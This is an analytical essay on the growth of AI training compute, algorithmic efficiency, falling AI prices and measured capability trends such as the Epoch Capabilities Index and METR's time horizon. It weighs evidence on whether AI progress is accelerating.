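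The installed stock of AI computing power has grown faster in recent years. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's share of it had grown 2.3x a year since 2019, and later estimated that the total across all major chip designers had grown 3.3x a year since 2022. The obvious cause is the rush to buy chips after the launch of ChatGPT. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's revenue from AI computing was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after.

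But the rush was a one-off, and growth in the computing power of chips sold per quarter has fallen from roughly 6x in 2023 to 2.5x a year since then. Growth may have slowed further, although Epoch AI does not find the slowdown statistically significant and thinks it may be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not booked any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026. Google's chips show no lull. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that Broadcom, which supplies them, doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

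The growth rate of the total stock should therefore fall. The stock is the sum of past sales, so if sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the stock's growth will slow towards 2.5x a year as the 2023 surge becomes a smaller part of the total.

Individual sites have also grown quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, or about 2.5x a year. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year.

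Known building plans imply slower growth than that. The largest known site in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, had the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta plans to have 3.7 million at its Hyperion site by January 2028, which would be a doubling about every eleven months. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a much larger site due to open in early 2028 would probably be under construction already. But companies can train one model across several sites, so the size of the largest site doesn't strictly limit the largest training run.

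### What could slow it down?

**Run length.** The length of training runs will probably stop growing first. A long run locks in the chips and algorithms available when it starts, and a competitor who starts later can use better ones. Suppose that technology improves at a continuous rate g and a company wants the best model it can finish by a fixed date. A run of length L must start L years before that date, so its effective size is proportional to L × e^(−gL). This is greatest when

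L = 1/g

If algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware 1.35x, g is ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4, and the best length for a training run is 8.6 months. Epoch AI gets the same figure, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. It expects the largest runs to reach that length around May 2027, but possibly any time from August 2025 to September 2029.

The length of training runs has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow 3.6x a year instead of 5x, unless companies compensated by adding chips faster. Faster progress elsewhere would tighten the limit on run length. If algorithms improved 10x a year, the optimal training run would last less than five months, so in this respect faster software progress would partly counteract growth in training compute.

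AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's usage, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Power needs grow more slowly than computing does because newer chips do more per watt. OpenAI's data centre capacity tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, while its computing power roughly quadrupled each year. OpenAI has forecast capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027.

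**Packaging and memory.** Manufacturers make an AI chip by joining processors, which do the arithmetic, to stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a step called advanced packaging. In 2025, packaging and memory held back production, not processors, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in March 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* shows that memory accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

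Memory speed matters especially for running models, because a chip has to read the model's parameters and the preceding text from memory to produce each new piece of text, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's total memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read their memory, is growing 4.1x a year, against 3.4x for computing capacity. Counting only arithmetic operations can therefore miss gains. In the year to late 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x.

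The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reported that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and that its customers were still asking for more. New factories take years to build, so supply can't respond quickly to a jump in demand. Epoch AI roughly estimated that demand for AI output was growing about 10x a year in the spring of 2026, three times as fast as the capacity to serve it.

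Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the hyperscalers were on course to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives a projection of over $1 trillion for 2027. In June, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on their savings. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs $38 billion up front, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts it at as much as $50 billion. McKinsey projects that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. The Information combined that projection with Huang's figure, which implies investment of around $7 trillion, and described capital as the main bottleneck.

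### How long can the growth last?

The most careful argument for a slowdown is that the leading labs have grown faster than the industry partly by taking a larger share of its chips, and that share cannot keep rising indefinitely. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 80% after five years. From then on, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's total.

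To keep compute growing 4x a year after that, with performance per dollar rising 1.49x a year, the labs would have to increase capital spending 2.7x a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, or roughly a sixth of current world output. Epoch AI concludes that the growth of compute can't continue "unless the world fundamentally changes soon". Some forecasters expect growth to slow after about 2028 or 2029, when the data centres now planned are in use, unless at least one AI company is earning around a trillion dollars a year by then.

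That condition could plausibly be met. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and was reportedly close to $45 billion by May. If it then tripled every year, it would reach a trillion dollars in early 2029. If it grew 10x a year, as it did in 2025, it would reach a trillion in the autumn of 2027. Growth usually slows as companies get larger, so the tenfold rate is unlikely to last much longer, but even the threefold rate would bring revenue to a trillion dollars at about the time the slowdown is supposed to begin.

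Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) also takes Anthropic's expansion as a sign that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing power and infrastructure, and its compute spending has been growing 4x a year. But it is only one company, and an unusually successful one, so investors may be less willing to fund others. On its trend page, Epoch AI also expects the growth in compute, cost and power to continue through 2030. That fits with the market-share argument only if the labs' room to grow lasts that long, or if spending accelerates.

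A slowdown would not stop the growth in computing power. When sales have been growing 2.5x a year, the latest year's chips make up 60% of all the computing power ever sold. If spending then stayed flat but each dollar bought 49% more every year, the total stock would still grow 1.9x in the first year, 1.7x in the second and 1.6x in the third, with the rate gradually falling towards 1.49x. Training runs that used a fixed share of that stock would grow at the same rates. That is much slower than 5x a year, but hardware would still be improving at about the pace of Moore's law.

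### Is the growth superexponential?

If growth were superexponential, the yearly factors would be higher in the recent period than in the earlier one:

| Measure | Earlier or longer period | Recent period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs | 4.2x (since 2018) | 5x (since 2020) |
| Performance per dollar | 1.49x (2016–2025, two Nvidia chips) | 1.49x (2023–2025) |
| Installed computing power | 2.3x (since 2019, Nvidia only) | 3.3x (since 2022) |
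| Largest supercomputer or data centre | 2.5x (2019–2025) | 3.3x (since August 2024) |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | 6x (2023) | 2.5x (since 2024) |

Three of the five growth rates rose, but none of these increases is good evidence of lasting acceleration. The intervals for training compute overlap, and the two estimates use different sets of models. Installed computing power grew faster because of a surge in buying in 2023, and single sites may have grown faster because companies concentrated more of their chips in one place. Sales of new computing power, which will determine the other rates in the long run, have slowed. Epoch AI also found that training compute grew faster before runs passed about 10^22 operations. Growth may have slowed because larger runs needed big dedicated clusters, though Epoch AI is not confident of the reason.

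Hardware alone shows fast exponential growth, with a bump in 2023, and no sign that its technology is improving at an increasing rate. If hardware growth does accelerate in the next few years, the most likely cause is increased funding. Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8x in early 2026. This looks superexponential, but it may only be a temporary effect of adding two steady trends, since OpenAI grew 3–4x a year over that period and Anthropic about 10x.

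## How fast are algorithms improving, and does that depend on hardware?

Chip technology is improving at a steady rate, so if AI progress is going to accelerate by feeding on itself, algorithms are the likelier place for it to start. To measure algorithmic progress, researchers fix a level of performance and find out how much training compute it took to reach that level in successive years. Suppose that in 2021 the most efficient model needed 9 × 10^22 operations to reach a certain test score, and that in 2023 a better-designed model reached it with 10^22. The requirement fell ninefold in two years, or 3x a year. In general, if it falls from C₁ to C₂ over t years,

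yearly factor = (C₁ ÷ C₂)^(1/t)

The rate of algorithmic progress is easy to calculate from good data, but such data are scarce. Developers often don't publish their training compute, and the best models answer nearly everything correctly on most benchmarks within a few years. With so few models to compare, one unusual pair can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. Anson Ho gives this example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and doubts that it reflects real progress.

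### Estimates since 2013

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace collected results from fields including chess and Go programs, factoring large numbers, physics simulation and some kinds of machine learning. She found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware. Her data were noisy, but most of the progress came in small steps.

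In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, applied the fixed-target method to image recognition. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image recognition contest in 2012. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that the training compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold over the seven years to 2019, or 1.7x a year. This result may not apply to the best models of the time, because it comes from a single target that was easy to reach by 2019.

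In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues gathered the size, training data, date and test results of hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula in which a model predicts text better if it has more parameters or more data, and in which each year's algorithms get more out of each parameter and each word of training data. They tried many versions of the formula and preferred the one that best predicted the results of models left out of the fit. That version gave the doubling time of 8.4 months, or a total gain of about 22,000x over the period.

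The uncertainty in this estimate depends heavily on the choice of formula. Pooling the ten best versions barely changed the median doubling time, at 7.8 months, but widened the 95% interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, or growth of 1.6x to 256x a year.

Most of the estimates from 2025 are higher. In Ho's list, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate 3x a year, and Scher's median estimate is 16x. Ho and his colleagues estimate 6x, which rose to 20x with a simpler regression. All have wide intervals, from about 2x to at least 40x. Ho's best guess in 2026 was that software progress is about 10x a year, counting every stage of training, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

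The increase is partly because the 2024 study covered only pretraining, while the newer ones include some of the gains from later stages. Those gains may be large. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on ordinary ones by as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have, at least on science and mathematics tests. Even the newer studies miss some of these gains, because developers publish so little about the compute they use after pretraining.

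Other corrections would lower the estimates. Developers sometimes tune models to popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is in practical use. Parker Whitfill objected that the 2024 study assumed every lab had equally good algorithms at any given date. Some labs have much better ones, and if these labs also have the most chips, the fit can't cleanly separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of more chips. Whitfill calculated that the true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of the study's estimate. Ho accepts the objection as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

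### Gains that grow with scale

A more basic problem is that an algorithm's advantage may depend on the size of the training run. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade.

The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove one improvement and measure how much more compute the model then needs. Most improvements, such as better ways of encoding word order, saved less than half of the compute. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them together implied that a modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as one from before 2017, but when they tested all the changes at once, it was only 7.9 times as efficient.

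The older model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one piece at a time. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the Transformer, which processes a whole passage at once and underlies nearly all of today's language models. The MIT team trained both kinds at a range of sizes and measured their loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text. Some loss is unavoidable because text is never fully predictable. They put that floor at 1.9, and found that the rest fell with training compute (C) as follows:

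Transformer: loss − 1.9 ∝ C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 ∝ C^(−0.067)

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's, so its advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an avoidable loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

The two exponents imply that an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with compute C. The Transformer's efficiency gain is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, which is proportional to C^0.39. So every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's apparent efficiency gain over an LSTM by about 2.4, even without any new algorithm.

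The paper identifies one other innovation that pays off more at scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model about five times larger and train it on about twice as much data. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model and data should grow equally, by about three times each. Following the wrong recipe costs little in small runs, like those on which the OpenAI team based it, but the waste grows as runs get larger. (The MIT team has to assume that developers really did follow each recipe in turn, which isn't clear for many models.)

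By extrapolation, all the innovations together make training 3,360 times more efficient than with an LSTM at about 10^22 operations, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of that gain. At 10^16 operations, the same innovations make training only about 20 times more efficient. From 2012 to 2023, the gains average 2.1x a year at the larger scale and 1.3x at the smaller one. A small developer that never increased its budget would have gained less from algorithms than from Moore's law.

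### Why the two trends may not multiply

Forecasts of effective compute often extend the trends in training compute and algorithmic efficiency separately. If the efficiency gain is itself proportional to C^0.39, effective compute is proportional to C^1.39. As long as training compute grows 4x a year, this looks exactly like two independent trends, 4x from hardware and 1.7x from algorithms. The difference becomes visible only when growth in compute slows down:

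| Yearly growth in training compute | Algorithmic gain, if independent | Effective compute, if independent | Algorithmic gain, if it depends on scale | Effective compute, if it depends on scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 1.7x | 6.9x | 1.7x | 6.9x |
| 2x | 1.7x | 3.4x | 1.3x | 2.6x |
| None | 1.7x | 1.7x | None | None |

If training compute grew 2x a year for five years, a forecaster who treated the trends as independent would expect effective compute to grow about 470-fold, but it would grow only about 120-fold. This is a limiting case because it assumes nobody finds new improvements, but it shows how a shortage of chips, electricity or money could slow measured algorithmic progress even if researchers worked as well as before.

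The measured rate also depends on the model chosen for comparison. Mixture-of-experts models are Transformers that use only part of the network for each word. In a series of ever larger ones, the efficiency gain over an LSTM grows 63% a year, but the gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at about 2x, so its growth rate is zero. An efficiency trend measured against a 2012 model could therefore continue for years without any improvement on today's methods.

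The MIT team's final experiments were small, running for three days on eight ageing graphics chips, and the largest model had 29 million parameters. The comparison with 2023 extrapolates the trend lines about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could range from about 500x to 36,000x, even if the curves still passed through the measured loss at 10^16 operations. LSTMs may also have done badly because researchers have spent far less effort learning how to train them at scale. Several earlier studies found that architecture made little difference to how quickly loss falls with compute, although one on speech found, like the MIT team, that Transformers improve faster than LSTMs.

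The general finding is more certain than the estimate of the total gain. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounted for most of the gain across the range of exponents tested. It is unclear whether the same holds for progress since 2023, which the experiments don't cover. Ho thinks it may not, because capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. This evidence is only suggestive, since labs disclose little about their recent training runs, but it fits better with progress coming from data.

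### Better data

Ten-fold progress every year would make DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, nearly a million times more efficient than GPT-2, from 2019. Ho doubts that changes in architecture explain so much, since the two models are fairly similar. Beren Millidge had argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the gains came from training data. Developers used to train on lightly filtered text scraped from the web. They now filter it heavily, mix the sources carefully and add text written by other models, often aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well.

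Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the claim directly. They took a publicly known training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The oldest dataset contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The makers of the newest trained a program to select the text that would most improve a model. At 10^19 operations, six years of improvement in data gave a 12x gain, compared with 3.7x for recipes.

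When Patel and Han measured recipe and data together, efficiency improved by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. Multiplying the separately measured gains would make the newest recipe and data 44 times more efficient than the oldest pair, which is too high, as in the MIT ablations. Their finding that recipe and data contribute almost independently to a model's test score therefore doesn't carry over to compute savings.

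Careful data selection probably matters less at larger scales, whereas Transformers matter more. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from careful selection. A very large one can absorb poorer text, and may do worse if developers filter so strictly that it trains on the same pages dozens of times. Patel and Han add that much research on model design aims to make larger runs possible, by keeping training stable or using memory more efficiently. Tests on small models don't measure that benefit.

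Progress from data also depends on hardware. Developers often use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, or train the smaller one to imitate it, which is called distillation. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of an earlier model, BERT, and took only 3% as much compute to train. But researchers usually don't count the compute that went into the larger model, so some of the apparent improvement in software comes from earlier use of hardware. Distillation also doesn't by itself let a lab surpass its best existing model. A lab that keeps selecting training data from the same web pages will eventually run out of improvements, unless synthetic data can replace new text.

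Ho's corrections have opposite effects on forecasts of an intelligence explosion. If software improves 10x a year rather than 3x, researchers have been more productive than most forecasters assume, and AI systems that took over their work might be too. But if much of the gain came from larger training runs, forecasters are crediting researchers with progress that depended on hardware. Ho concluded that a software-only explosion was less likely than he had thought, though still possible.

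### A race on fixed hardware

The NanoGPT speedrun is close to a controlled test of what people can achieve without more hardware. In this public contest, people compete to train a small language model, originally the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 on a set of web text in the shortest time. Everyone uses eight H100 chips. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time 31-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

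Most of that improvement came early. The record had fallen to about three minutes by mid-January 2025, a 15-fold gain in less than eight months, but the time only halved over the next fourteen months. The early gains came mainly from adopting techniques that were already standard elsewhere, which helps explain the slowdown. By METR's classification of the records, imported ideas account for 6.7x of the total speed-up, adapted ones for 3.0x and newly invented ones for 1.6x. About a third of the later records rested on new inventions, compared with only one of the first twenty.

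Training time also differs from compute. Some records came from software that kept the chips busier, which shortened training without reducing the number of operations. To estimate algorithmic progress in the narrower sense of needing fewer operations, Whitfill compared the speedrun with the original training of GPT-2 in 2019, as did Gundlach in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. METR reports that both found the number of operations falling about 1.6x to 1.7x a year.

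METR's classification, published in April 2026, also compared human and AI contributions. Four of the 77 records credited an AI system alongside a person. All four systems were specialised research agents, not general coding assistants, and none of their ideas was deep or new by METR's standard. One sped up a calculation by combining several steps. Another, called Station, found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings for months, which no human contributor had noticed. But four records are too few to show that AI has shallower ideas than people, and METR judged them similar to a random sample of recent human records. Nobody published how many failed attempts the agents made, how much compute they used or how much people guided them. METR (2026) warned in July that reports of AI contributions to such contests favour the successes.

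The speedrun is more clearly limited as evidence about frontier training, because a trick that helps a model with 124 million parameters may do nothing for one with hundreds of billions. Some tricks do transfer, such as Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. It first appeared in the third record and later helped to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But the contest doesn't reward ideas that help only at a much larger scale, and those may be the most valuable.

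The available measurements can be set side by side:

| What was measured | Period | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 2012–2019 | 1.7x |
| Language models at 10^16 operations | 2012–2023 | 1.3x |
| Language models at 10^19 operations, including data | 2019–2025 | 1.6x |
| Training a GPT-2-level model | 2019–2026 | 1.6–1.7x |
| Language models extrapolated to about 10^22 operations | 2012–2023 | 2.1x |
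| Hundreds of published language models | 2012–2023 | about 3x |
| Ho's best guess for all stages of training | 2026 | 10x |

The small-scale measurements all fall between 1.3x and 1.7x a year, well below the estimates that include large models, as we would expect if gains grow with scale. But large models have also benefited from private data and later training stages, which the small experiments leave out, so we can't tell from the table alone how much of the difference is due to scale.

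Some algorithmic progress would probably continue if training runs stopped growing. At 1.5x a year, training efficiency would still double about every 20 months, roughly as fast as the price-performance of AI chips. This progress would still depend partly on hardware, because many of the ideas that helped in small models came from researchers with access to much bigger machines. Labs may also need large experiments to find methods that look unimpressive at small scale.

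### Falling prices

The price of using AI has fallen much faster than any of the small-scale measurements suggest. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

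The rate varied with the kind of test and, above all, with how long ago models had first reached that level of performance. Costs fell 16x to 19x a year in mathematics and 7x to 10x in games. The cost of a new level of performance fell at a rate of 75x a year at first, but two years later the rate had slowed to 4.7x. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI ranged from 9x to 900x a year, depending on the level of performance.

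Falling prices reflect the cost of running a model, not the efficiency of training it, and they can result from cheaper chips, competition that squeezes profit margins or investors subsidising users. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate some of these causes for prices between April 2024 and November 2025. On a science benchmark, the price of achieving a given score fell 5.3x a year among the best-value models. It fell 4.6x among models that anyone can download and run, which leave less room for profit. Dividing that 4.6x by the yearly improvement in hardware, 1.43x, leaves 3.2x for better algorithms. The same calculation for a mathematics benchmark gives 3.3x, although the overall price fell 11.7x a year. Both intervals are wide, from about 1.4x to 8x, but the estimates suggest that prices can fall at very different rates even when technical progress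 is similar.

Even that 3x refers to the operations needed to run a model, and a developer can reduce those by using more compute in training. A small model trained for longer can match a larger one and takes fewer operations to run. Patel and Han note that labs train frontier models on up to 100 times as much data per parameter as would make the best use of the training compute. Distillation similarly shifts some of the compute to training a larger model.

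Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose 3x to 18x a year, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. If the price of a given ability falls tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much reasoning, using the best model costs ten times as much.

Indices of the whole market show slower price falls than Roodman and Bye found. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted the list prices of hundreds of models for capability and found a fall of about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gave heavily used models more weight and put the fall at about 70% a year. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that can do a task, while an index also counts the many models that are not the best value. Zhu's estimate is for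 the price per token (a word or piece of a word). His data on the price per completed task were too limited to establish any decline or to test the 13x figure. Neither kind of price series can show whether research on training methods has accelerated.

### Investment as a common cause

Training compute and algorithms could also improve together simply because the same money pays for both. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute spending has grown from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $40 billion a year, and OpenAI's has been tripling each year. Companies that raise money on this scale also hire more researchers, buy more data and run more experiments.

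If a lab's budget tripled every year and it always spent the same shares on training runs, research and data, its training compute and algorithmic efficiency would follow closely matching trends. This would happen even if larger training runs did nothing to improve its algorithms and better algorithms did nothing to bring in more chips. If investors lost interest, both trends would flatten together, and it would be easy to conclude mistakenly that one had held back the other.

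To distinguish these explanations, we would need cases where hardware and research effort don't grow together. Suppose a shortage of memory chips stopped training runs from growing while investors kept paying for more researchers and data. If the efficiency gains come mainly from scale, measured algorithmic progress should slow sharply. If money was driving both trends, progress should continue at close to its old pace, slowed only by the loss of experiments that researchers could no longer run.

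Existing cases give only limited evidence on whether algorithmic progress depends on hardware. DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute, which shows that a lab can gain a lot from software without matching a rival's hardware. But DeepSeek may have relied heavily on distillation, and it was using an approach that OpenAI had already shown to work. The speedrun holds hardware fixed, but only at a tiny scale.

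A slowdown in compute growth would provide a better test, though not an immediate one. If growth in training compute slows around 2029, AI progress might not slow for another two or three years, according to Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025).

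## Have measured AI capabilities accelerated?

If chips and training methods had begun to speed each other up, AI models should be improving faster too. Researchers mostly track this improvement with two measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. Both began to rise faster in about 2024, the year the first reasoning models appeared. It is much less clear whether they have kept accelerating since then.

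### The Epoch Capabilities Index

ECI places many benchmarks on one scale, so it can keep tracking progress after the best models have mastered the older ones. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability (θ), and each benchmark has a difficulty (b) and a slope (a), which sets how sharply scores rise with ability:

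expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above that should score 73%, and a model three units above should score 95%. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models took both the older and the newer tests.

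The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so ten points is half the gap between them. A model that scores 160 isn't "twice as capable" as one that scores 80. A steady rise in ECI means the odds of passing a given test grow by a constant factor each year, much like a steady rise in a chess rating.

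Even that interpretation depends on the formula. Someone could stretch the upper part of the scale, change the shape of the curve to compensate, and fit every benchmark score just as well. The ranking of the models would stay the same, but a straight trend would curve. So ECI is better evidence about which model is ahead than about whether progress is accelerating.

A single score also hides differences between subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics, but Fable led on software engineering by 167 to 164.

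### METR's time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as how long people take to do the tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time.

The current version of the measure, 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. A task might be to write a function or train a classifier, and a program scores the result. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure. Software engineers typically make about four attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success (p) to the human time in minutes (t):

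ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects the model's strength, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

If α is 3 and β is 0.5, the horizon is 2^6, or 64 minutes. The same model would complete 62% of tasks that take a person 32 minutes and 18% of those that take eight and a half hours. Its 80% horizon would be nine minutes, so someone who needed reliable work would find it much less impressive than the 64-minute figure suggests.

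METR's estimate doesn't depend on how long the AI takes, so a horizon of an hour doesn't mean that the model works for an hour. It also doesn't mean that the model could do half of all hour-long office tasks, because METR's tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic scorer, which most office work lacks.

### Eight candidate curves

Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves, from April 2026, covered four measures of capability. Two were ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. For the third, Epoch AI combined several mathematics benchmarks, applying the item response formula to individual questions. The fourth was a similar index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine learning problems. The candidate curves were:

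| Curve | How the measure's yearly gain behaves |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Stays constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Changes once, possibly with a jump in level |
| A line with at most one bend | May change once, at a date chosen by the fit |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
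| Exponential | Rises by a constant factor each year |
| Hyperbola | Becomes infinite at a definite date |

The study used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means that the horizon in minutes grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means that it grows double-exponentially.

Epoch AI first fitted each curve to models up to January 2024 for time horizons and June 2024 for ECI. It measured the error on models from the next six months, then added one more observation to the fit and repeated the process.

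Epoch AI also varied which models it counted. In one version it used only models that set a record, and in another it used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In a third, it drew lines between successive records so that more frequent releases alone would not look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in every version.

Three of the four measures accelerated relative to a single straight line from 2023 onwards. The best-performing fit used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. In it, reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

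WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on working under such limits. But the benchmark also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change of slope.

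### One change or continuous acceleration?

A trend made of two straight lines describes progress that sped up once. Within the same few months, labs did much more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and companies used more computing power for each answer. Any of these changes could have raised the rate of progress, even if AI systems had not improved AI research at all.

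The two-line description also benefited from hindsight. Epoch AI chose its candidates when reasoning models were already known to have been important, and a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known where to divide the data.

Epoch AI tested the ranking by removing one observation at a time (or a tenth of the data at a time, in the versions with daily values) and checking whether another curve ranked first. Several curves, including continuously accelerating ones, remained plausible for each of the three measures, so the study could not establish a precise growth rate.

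An invented example shows why they are so hard to tell apart. Suppose an index gains 8 points a year for two years and 20 points a year after that. Someone who has half-yearly data for the first three and a half years fits a quadratic curve to it:

| Year | Two straight lines | Fitted quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 16 | 18 |
| 3 | 36 | 35 |
| 3.5 (last data) | 46 | 46 |
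| 4.5 | 66 | 72 |
| 6.5 | 106 | 140 |

Over the period the data cover, the two curves never differ by much more than 2 points, which is no more than the gap between rival models released in the same season. Three years after the data end, the curves are 34 points apart, and one is still getting steeper. A hyperbola could fit the same data and predict an infinite score by then.

Later scores give a rough check on whether the acceleration was continuous or a one-off change. ECI rose by 20 points in the 14 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025). A little over a year later, in the autumn of 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166, another 16 points higher. Continuous acceleration should have made the second gain larger. A one-off change could make it slightly smaller, because the first period included the jump from ordinary models to reasoning models. However, this check uses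 only three models, and newer models have since overtaken Astra.

By contrast, Anthropic's internal version of ECI appears to have accelerated. Cotra reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that it has risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year before.

### The time horizon record

GPT-4, from 2023, has a time horizon of about four minutes. METR estimated a time horizon of four hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 (discussed by METR's David Rein on the podcast AXRP, episode 47, 2026). Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later at about 12 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon therefore doubled about three times between Opus 4.5 and Astra, in under a year.

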